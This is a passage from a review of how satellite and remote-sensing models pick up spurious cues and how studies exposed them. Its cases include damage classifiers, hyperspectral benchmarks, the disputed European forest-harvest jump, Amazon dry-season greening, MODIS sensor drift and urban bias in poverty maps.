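The retrained classifier detected slightly more isolated damaged buildings, but it also mislabelled more isolated intact buildings as damaged. This suggests that it became more likely to predict "damaged" in general, rather than better at using the building itself. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. The earlier test used 45 buildings from the Palu disaster, which also supplied the composites, while Guo and colleagues tested a different model on 704 isolated damaged buildings from many disasters.

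A model can learn to recognise images edited with a particular method, perhaps from traces of the blending or from how little else in the scene has changed. Neither study determined which. Either way, once a model has trained on one kind of edit, its score on a test made with the same edit is no longer evidence of how it behaves on real images.

### Crops in hyperspectral images

The building study changed the surroundings and kept the target, whereas *Rethinking HyperSpectral Image Classification (HSIC) Benchmark with Explainability (xAI)* (Dabo, Linardi and Paris, 2026) did the opposite with hyperspectral images, which have a hundred or more narrow bands per pixel. The models receive a small square of pixels, typically 7 by 7, and predict the land cover or crop of the middle pixel.

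Each of the three benchmark datasets is a single image, so how it is split into training and test data matters a great deal. Dabo and colleagues trained five models once with a random split of the pixels and once with training data from the right side of the image and test data from the left. For the left-right split, they masked a strip along the boundary so that no pixel could appear in both a training square and a test square.

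| Dataset | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, separate sides |
|---|---|---|
| Indian Pines (mostly crops) | 95–100% | 39–65% |
| Salinas (crops) | 99–100% | 82–86% |
| Pavia University (city) | 99–100% | 63–70% |

They then set the target area to zero in every band, left the surroundings as they were, and measured how much the probability of the correct class fell on average:

effect = average p(correct class | original square) − average p(correct class | square with the target blanked)

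One study blanked the middle pixel alone, then the middle 3 by 3 pixels, then the middle 5 by 5, and measured the effect as the drop in the model's predicted probability. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40, the effect is 0.50. The effect should be large for a model that relies on the target and small for one that relies on the surroundings.

For the three models that Dabo and colleagues examined this way, the effect was consistently positive after training on separate sides. After training on a random split, blanking the middle pixel had almost no effect, and blanking larger areas quickly raised the effect to its maximum. They conclude that random sampling hides which part of the square a model uses. They also warn against interpreting the large edits, because blanking 5 by 5 pixels removes 51% of a 7-by-7 square, and all of the 5-by-5 square that one of the models receives, so the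 predictions are mostly noise.

The near-zero effect for the middle pixel could also occur without a shortcut. In the middle of a wheat field, the eight pixels around the target are also wheat, so a model can lose the target and still have plenty of legitimate evidence. Replacing the surrounding pixels with those of another crop while keeping the target would distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers did not edit the surroundings. The training sets also differed in size, with 30% of the pixels in the random split and 60–70% in the other, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the split.

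### Testing season

The same logic applies to cues in satellite images. Some of these tests need no image editing, because satellites photograph the same place repeatedly. To test for a seasonal cue, a team can use an image from a different date while keeping the place and label the same.

Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection*, collected Sentinel-2 images of the Warsaw area from 65 dates between 2019 and 2025. They trained a building-detection model on each date, picked the best model for each month and applied it to the images from all the other dates. Buildings stay in place from month to month, and the researchers excluded test areas where construction or demolition had changed the buildings. A prediction that changes with the month must come from something else. It could be snow, leaves, shadows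 or the angle of the sun, since all of these change together.

This works less well when the season hides real evidence. *SSL4Eco* (2025) tested several models on estimating forest biomass from summer and winter images, and all did worse on the snow-covered winter images. Snow covers part of what a model needs to estimate biomass, so even a model without a shortcut could lose accuracy.

Retraining the classifier also changes what a test shows. *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* recomputed the embeddings of French farmland from shorter periods and mapped 18 crop types. The mIoU was 58.3 with a full year of images, 53.7 with June alone and 24.6 with October alone. Because the researchers trained a new classifier for each period, the scores measure how much information about crops each period contains, not how far an existing classifier depends on that information, as they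 point out. A test of use would train the classifier once on full-year embeddings, recompute some embeddings without the June images, and run the same classifier on them.

### Testing sensor and processing cues

A team can test whether a model uses a sensor cue by deleting observations. In the mangrove example, the labelled mangroves lay where two satellite passes overlap and had about twice as many observations as the other wetlands. The team could drop half the observations of each mangrove pixel, recompute the embedding and run the unchanged classifier. If the classifier then labels many mangroves "other wetland", it probably uses the observation count.

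Deleting data also removes real information. In the French crop test, a simple classifier scored 48.4 with all of a year's observations and 25.5 with four per sensor. The type of error also helps distinguish this effect from reliance on the observation count. Lost information should scatter the mangrove pixels over several classes, while reliance on the count should push them towards the class that had fewer observations in training.

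*On What Depends the Robustness of Multi-source Models to Missing Data* (2025) applies a coarser version of this test to crop data by withholding whole data sources at test time and recording the loss in F1. Some of the models it compares were also trained with sources randomly removed. Because their training included missing sources, a drop in their scores is easier to interpret.

ESA changed how it processes Sentinel-2 images in January 2022 and has since reprocessed the older ones, which allows an almost perfect test. A team that kept its original downloads has two versions of the same scene, with the same land, date and weather. It can run its model on both, using the conversion formula from training. If the predictions differ, the processing caused the difference.

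### Testing places on either side of an edge

A researcher can't change a county's location, but can compare places that are almost the same except for the suspected cue. For example, two pixels 10 metres apart on either side of a swath edge usually have the same soil, weather and crop. Some neighbouring pixels differ even without an edge between them, so the test also needs comparison pairs with both pixels just inside the edge.

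Ai2 used this comparison to check OlmoEarth v1.3, whose embeddings the program computes in large square windows. Pixels near a window's border have context on one side only, which left a faint seam every 20.48 kilometres. The similarity of neighbouring pixels across the border, relative to neighbours just inside it, was 0.960. After the developers added a margin of 48 pixels around each window, this relative similarity rose to 0.994, and the embeddings inside the windows stayed the same. Both figures are medians over six edges at three sites.

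Like the steps that Ball and colleagues found in Tessera's first version, this shows that an artefact was in the embeddings, not that any map used it. To test whether a map did use it, a team could run its classifier on, say, 1,000 pairs across a swath edge and 1,000 pairs just inside it. If the predicted class differs in 90 pairs across the edge and in 40 inside it, the edge changes the prediction for about 5% of the pairs that cross it.

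The method is less suitable at a national border, because farming itself can change there. Larger regional differences have no matching pairs. For those, a team could remove the location information from the embedding, which risks removing other useful information as described above, or give the model labels from the new region and see what it learns.

### When an edited image looks like no real image

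The main objection to counterfactual tests is that the prediction may change because the edited image is unrealistic rather than because the model uses the cue. For example, no land pixel has zero reflectance in 200 bands, and a house pasted onto a lawn has a hard edge and no path, shadow or scattered debris around it.

The building study's results are partial evidence against the pasted edges as the explanation. If the edges made the models predict damage, the damaged buildings should have stayed "damaged" after being moved, and if the edges made them predict no damage, the intact buildings should have stayed "intact". Instead, the predictions changed to match the new neighbours in both cases, which a single effect of pasting can't explain. Pasting a building among neighbours like its old ones would test directly whether pasting affects the predictions, but Guo and colleagues don't report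 this control.

Their real isolated buildings also give a check on the size of the effect. The table compares the seven models that have both results.

| | Real isolated buildings | Moved buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged among intact neighbours, detected | 50–68% | 11–23% |
| Intact among damaged neighbours, classified as damaged | 25–43% | 73–87% |

Both tests suggest that the models use the street, but the errors are much larger for the moved buildings. Some of the gap comes from the stricter conditions of the relocation test. The neighbours of a moved building were all intact or all badly damaged, while a real isolated building may have a few neighbours like itself. The real cases also include floods. The rest of the gap could come from the missing debris or from the pasting, and the study doesn't separate these effects. The relocation test is therefore good evidence that the models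 use the street, while the figures for real buildings better indicate how often this leads to a wrong label after a disaster.

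## What went wrong in environmental monitoring, and what caught it?

Two disputes, over logging in Europe and the dry season in the Amazon, began when analysts mistook a change in the measurements for a change in the forest. Nobody has shown that a trained model relied on a shortcut in either case. By contrast, the evidence suggests that models used to map poverty from satellite images rely heavily on one cue, whether a place is urban or rural.

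### The claim about European forests

In July 2020, Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in *Abrupt Increase in Forest Harvested Area over Europe After 2015* that logging in the European Union had jumped. Across 26 countries, the area harvested each year was 49% larger in 2016–2018 than in 2011–2015, and the biomass lost was 69% greater. Sweden and Finland together accounted for more than half of the extra area. The EU's forests absorb carbon equal to about 10% of its greenhouse gas emissions, so a lasting rise on this scale would have threatened its climate targets. The researchers thought growing demand for wood was the most likely cause, but acknowledged that this was hard to prove.

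Their data came from Global Forest Change, a University of Maryland map that gives the year each 30-metre Landsat pixel lost its trees. They counted the lost pixels for each year, removed losses from fires and major windstorms, and treated the rest as harvest. They also compared mapped losses with high-resolution images, which shows how much of the mapped loss is real but not how much real loss the map misses.

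The share of real loss that the map detects had changed over the years. The University of Maryland lists the causes in its usage notes for *Global Forest Change 2000–2020*. Landsat 8, which began supplying images in 2013, has a much less noisy sensor than Landsat 7. The satellites also take more images, over 250,000 a year recently compared with under 150,000 in the early 2000s. And the mapmakers kept improving the algorithm as they added each year's data. Weisse and Potapov (2021), in *Assessing Trends in Tree Cover Loss Over 20 Years of Data*, confirm that detection improved, particularly from 2015 onwards. In the temperate forests of Europe and North America, the newer data are more sensitive to selective logging, which removes only some of the trees.

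Counting mapped pixels alone can't distinguish better detection from more logging. Suppose foresters cut 100,000 hectares every year. If the map finds 60% of this in the first period and 80% in the second, the mapped annual harvest rises by a third, from 60,000 to 80,000 hectares, even though the actual harvest is unchanged.

### How critics traced the jump

Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues (2021), including Potapov, one of the map's makers, argued in *Concerns about reported harvests in European forests* that the jump was largely an artefact. They found similar jumps after 2015 in the map's figures for temperate forests in Asia and North America, where European policy can't have been the cause. For Italy, they found that annual harvest estimates rose with the map's accuracy (R² = 0.69), which an earlier study had measured against harvests mapped in the field. They also pointed out that harvests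 the old algorithm missed could enter the map later under the wrong year, shifting area from the first period to the second.

Some of the supposed harvest followed storm or insect damage and wasn't planned logging. Palahí and colleagues compared the apparent logging hotspots with records of storm damage in Germany, Poland and Austria, bark beetle damage in the Czech Republic and insect attacks in Spain, and found that many of the hotspots were in the damaged areas. Timber statistics showed that harvests rose only about 6% between the two periods.

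None of this measured how well the map detected harvests in Sweden and Finland, where most of the mapped increase was. Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues (2021) did so in *No “Abrupt increase in harvested forest area over Europe after 2015”*, using more than 45,000 field observations from the two countries' national forest inventories, in which crews revisit plots at intervals and record what has happened to the trees. They found that the harvested area had increased marginally after 2015, if at all, while the map's sensitivity to harvests and thinnings had risen abruptly.

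They had submitted this analysis to *Nature* in January 2021, but the journal declined it, and the full paper appeared elsewhere in 2022. The final comparison used more than 120,000 field observations, according to *Harvested forest area in Europe did not increase abruptly*, a summary from the lead researcher's institute, NIBIO. The summary adds that official statistics for the period show a moderate increase in Finland and no change in Sweden.

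### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues (2021), in *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al*, accepted that the inconsistency had affected the size of their result, but not that it explained the increase. They noted that the map's documentation mentioned an algorithm change in 2011 but none in 2015. They also argued that a more sensitive algorithm should have raised the figures everywhere. Forestry-related loss on the same map had risen by 24% in Canada, 16% in the United States and 3% in Russia, but by 59% in the EU.

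They then estimated the harvested area from a stratified random sample of 5,337 points in Sweden and Finland, using the design-based method that the validation standards recommend, which their first paper had not done. Interpreters examined aerial photographs and very detailed satellite images, and used Landsat time series to date each harvest. They counted a pixel as harvested only if it had lost more than half its tree cover, so the estimates cover clear-cuts but not thinning.

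| Sweden and Finland | Harvest per year, 2011–2015 | Harvest per year, 2016–2018 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting map pixels | 381,000 ha | 587,000 ha | 54% |
| Sample of points | 387,000 ha | 523,000 ha | 35% (± 16 points) |

By this estimate, the map's inconsistency accounts for about a third of the increase. The sample suggests that the excess came from points that had lost less than half of their tree cover. Their share of the points that the map marked as loss rose from 16% to 25%, while the share of real clear-cuts that the map found hardly changed, at 83% in the first period and 84% in the second.

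The result was different on the inventory plots, where the map became much better at finding harvests too. Each side therefore questions the other's reference data. Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues object to using Landsat in any form to check a map made from Landsat. The interpreters dated harvests from yearly mosaics, in which software fills cloudy gaps by interpolation, so a harvest could appear a year or more late.

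Even a few such errors could matter. If interpreters had mistakenly moved 97,000 hectares, or 5% of the first period's total, from the first period to the second, the true annual harvests would be 406,000 and 490,000 hectares, an increase of 21% instead of 35%. Nobody has measured how often this happened, so this calculation shows only how sensitive a comparison of two short periods is to dating errors.

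Ceccherini's group objected that crews visit the inventory plots only every five years, and that Breidenbach's group had taken the year of a harvest from the satellite map wherever the map recorded one. Breidenbach's group answered that any effect of this would favour the map. That seems right, because late dates copied from the map would also have shifted harvests in the plot data into the second period. The plots still showed little or no increase. Together with the official statistics, this makes the original 49% very hard to defend, although a smaller rise in clear-cutting remains possible.

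The reply holds up better on storms and insects. Ceccherini and colleagues compared their estimates with national figures for salvage logging, the removal of damaged trees. Their method found far too little in the first period, 6.3 million cubic metres a year against a reported 41.7 million. But it was too low by nearly the same amount in the second period (31.7 against 66.6 million), so the increase was about 25 million cubic metres a year in both sources, and the error barely affected the trend.

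The problem arose from comparing the output of several versions of a model, and finding it required reference data from both periods. Interpretability played no part in the dispute, since an attribution map explains one prediction by one version.

### A larger sample for Europe

*A European forest disturbance database for robust area estimation and map validation* (Senf, Wieland-Glasmann and colleagues, September 2026) provides a sample large enough to check several maps at once. Eleven trained interpreters labelled 1,000 sites in each of 35 countries, recording for every year from 1985 to 2023 whether the site had lost more than half of its canopy. The table compares the estimated total for 2001 to 2018, which includes losses from logging, fire, storms and insects, with other sources.

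| Source | Area disturbed, 2001–2018 |
|---|---|
| New sample | 26.5 million ha |
| Earlier sample, published in 2021 | 38.2 million ha |
| Global Forest Change map | 17.5 million ha |
| European Forest Disturbance Atlas, 2025 | 36.5 million ha |
| Newest map from Senf's group, 2026 | 29.1 million ha |

Global Forest Change mapped about a third less disturbance than the sample. When a map misses that much, better detection can easily look like a real increase in disturbance.

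The European Forest Disturbance Atlas had the opposite problem. Viana-Soto and Senf (2025) trained its classifier on a consistent series of summer images, partly to make the years comparable. Its total area is still more than a third higher than the new sample's. Consistent inputs protect a trend from one kind of error, but they don't make the area right. Senf and colleagues conclude that the Atlas has more false detections than missed ones. They don't say what causes the false detections, and no study has looked inside the classifier for a misleading cue.

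The samples also give different results. Measured against the 2021 sample, the Atlas would appear about 4% too low, and the Global Forest Change map would appear to miss more than half of all disturbance. When the researchers relabelled 100 sites from the new sample, 90% of the labels matched the first round. That is good for difficult images, but it means human labels add uncertainty beyond what a confidence interval for the sample covers.

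The new data don't settle the harvest dispute either. They show a 97% probability that disturbance in northern Europe increased over the four decades, but they don't separate logging from storms and insects. The interpreters also relied on Landsat whenever it conflicted with high-resolution images, so the objection from Breidenbach's group would apply here too.

### Did the Amazon turn green in the dry season?

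Several satellite studies had reported that the Amazon rainforest becomes greener in the dry season. This seemed to show that sunlight limits the forest's growth more than water does, so it grows best when the clouds clear. If so, the forest might cope well with some droughts.

*Amazon forests maintain consistent canopy structure and greenness during the dry season* (Morton, Nagol and colleagues, 2014) attributed the apparent greening to the positions of the sun and the satellite. Tree crowns in a rough canopy cast shadows on each other. A sensor sees mostly sunlit leaves when the sun is behind it, and more shade when the sun is to the side or in front. *Nature*'s news service, quoted in Mongabay's *Amazon rainforest does not green up during the dry season* (2014), explained that the forest only looks greener when sun and sensor are both in the south of the sky.

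A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose sunlit crowns reflect 45% of near-infrared light and shaded ones 15%. If 30% of the visible canopy is in shade, a pixel reflects 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 15 = 36%. If the shaded part shrinks to 15%, the pixel reflects 40.5%, an eighth more, even though no new leaves have grown. Living leaves are bright in the near-infrared, so an analyst would read this as growth.

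Morton's group used three checks. First, they corrected the satellite record for the angles, and the seasonal change disappeared. Second, they compared it with measurements from a satellite lidar, which doesn't depend on the position of the sun because it sends out its own laser pulses. The lidar data showed no seasonal change in the canopy either. Third, they simulated how light travels through a forest that stays the same all year while the angles vary, which works like a counterfactual test. The results agreed with the corrected record.

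Other researchers replied that the correction had removed an artefact but that the greening was partly real. Images from the MODIS instrument still showed a statistically significant seasonal change after these researchers made their own correction for the angles. Measurements of carbon dioxide exchange at four towers across the equatorial Amazon showed that the canopy's capacity for photosynthesis rises in the dry season. Cameras at two of the towers recorded tree crowns putting out new leaves, mostly in the dry months.

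The lidar and camera results may both be correct. If trees replace old leaves with young ones, the canopy's colour and photosynthesis can change while its height and thickness stay nearly the same, and lidar would miss the change because it measures structure. But the towers stand in only a few places, so they can't show how much of the basin behaves this way.

No trained model was involved, only a formula that turns reflectance into greenness, so interpretability methods had nothing to explain. But the case is a useful warning for anyone who finds a spurious cue in a model, because showing that an artefact could produce a signal doesn't rule out other sources of that signal.

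### The ageing of Terra's MODIS sensor

Sensor wear has also misled analysts using the MODIS record. NASA operates two MODIS instruments, one on the Terra satellite, with data since 2000, and one on Aqua, with data since 2002. Terra's sensor gradually lost sensitivity, most of all in the blue band, and the calibration at first did not fully correct for the loss. As a result, Terra's data showed vegetation losing greenness in places where the plants had not changed.

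The blue band matters even for an index that doesn't contain it, because the processing software uses it to estimate haze:

1. The worn sensor reports too little blue light.
2. The software concludes that the air is clearer than it is.
3. It subtracts too little haze from the red band, so the ground seems to reflect more red light than it does.
4. A greenness index that compares near-infrared with red light goes down.

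For example, a forest that reflects 4% of red and 40% of near-infrared light has an index of 0.36 / 0.44, or 0.82. If the red value comes out one percentage point too high, the index drops to 0.35 / 0.45, or 0.78. An error that grows to this size over a decade looks like slow forest decline.

Comparing Terra's data with Aqua's exposed the fault. Aqua's sensor had aged less and showed much less browning over the same land and years. NASA revised Terra's calibration and reprocessed the archive as Collection 6, which removed most of the false decline. This kind of comparison requires no labels or knowledge of how a model works, but the two sensors must not age in the same way. A model trained on several years of the older data could still learn to use the drift as a cue for the date.

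### Poverty maps that recognise cities

Household surveys of poverty are expensive, and many countries carry them out only every few years. Researchers therefore train models to predict wealth from satellite images, and governments have used the resulting maps to direct aid in countries including Togo, Malawi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The models do well in the usual tests. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) examined what that accuracy consists of.

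The researchers used surveys from ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Peru and the United States. For each surveyed region they took a ready-made set of 4,000 image features, trained a linear model on 75% of the regions and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with 100 random splits, then scored the same predictions separately for urban and rural regions. The last row of the table comes from a simulated aid programme for the poorest fifth of regions, and shows the share of selected regions that belonged to that fifth.

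| Range across ten countries | Whole country | Urban regions only | Rural regions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of predicted and surveyed wealth | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Correct choices in the aid programme | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

In every country, the rank correlation was substantially lower within urban regions, rural regions or both. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing cities, which are richer on average, from the countryside. In line with this, the models did better in countries where wealth and urbanisation are more closely correlated.

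A model that recognised only cities could still look useful for finding poor regions. Suppose a country has 50 rural and 50 urban regions, and 18 of the 20 poorest are rural. To select the 20 poorest, the model would pick 20 rural regions at random. On average, 7.2 of them (36%) would be among the poorest, compared with 20% if regions were picked at random from the whole country. But the model would always miss the two poor urban regions, and within rural areas its choices would be no better than chance.

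In eight countries, the simulated aid programmes gave rural regions too little, by 1 to 5 percentage points. Models trained to minimise average error pull their predictions towards the national mean, which makes poor rural regions look better off than they are. In the Philippines and the United States, rural regions received 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth and urbanisation are less closely related there, and the models seem to have failed to identify poor people in cities.

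Any imprecise measure of wealth would misdirect some aid, so Aiken and colleagues also ran the programmes on the surveyed wealth with random noise added, equal in average size to the model's errors. The noisy figures favoured urban regions almost everywhere, including in the Philippines and the United States. The satellite predictions favoured rural regions in those two countries, so that bias must come from something specific to the predictions.

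City buildings are reasonable evidence of wealth when ranking all the regions of a country, but in a programme that covers only cities, every region has them, and the model has little other evidence to use.

A spatial split would probably have missed the problem, because cities tend to be richer than the countryside throughout a country. Holding out blocks exposed the biomass model in central Africa because what that model had learned held only near its training data. Aiken and colleagues deliberately used random splits, since these maps usually fill gaps between surveyed places. They found the weakness by scoring the model separately in cities and in the countryside. They had reason to suspect that the model relied on this difference, because earlier work had found built-up land to be a key predictor in such models.

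This is the only one of these cases in which anyone examined a model's internal representation. Aiken and colleagues reduced the 4,000 image features to two principal components, which captured 90% to 98.5% of the variation, and plotted the regions. The features strongly signaled whether a region was urban or rural before any model had been trained to predict wealth. That helps explain the low scores within each group, but it doesn't prove that the wealth models used this signal, because the study has no counterfactual test. The scores by group would have revealed the problem without the plot, while the plot alone wouldn't have shown how much the problem affected accuracy.

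Both remedies require a reliable urban or rural label for every region on the map. Aiken and colleagues shifted the predictions so that the urban and rural averages matched the survey, which often brought the aid allocation closer to the correct one. In the Philippines and the United States, the shift can make the allocation worse because it moves still more aid to rural regions. Setting separate thresholds for urban and rural regions brought the allocation close to correct everywhere. When the researchers predicted the labels from the same images, the thresholds brought no improvement and the shift helped in few countries, probably because the images add little about cities that the wealth model hasn't already used.

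Even with perfect thresholds, the model would struggle to find the poorest districts within a city. Aiken and colleagues suggest adding data that vary between neighbourhoods, such as mobile phone records, social media data or crowdsourced maps.

### A burned-area map outside its training region

The researchers knew which cue to test in the poverty maps, but nobody knew the cue in advance for the 2026 map of California wildfires by Knezevic's group. Checking that the map captured nearly all of the officially recorded burned area did not reveal its false alarms in places without a recorded fire.

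The mapmakers found the false alarms themselves, by looking at satellite images of the largest patches that matched no official record. Automatically counting every mismatch as an error would have made the map look worse than it is, because almost half of those patches were real fires that the records had missed. As with the harvest map, checking the same places again with better evidence revealed the errors. Interpretability played no part in finding them.
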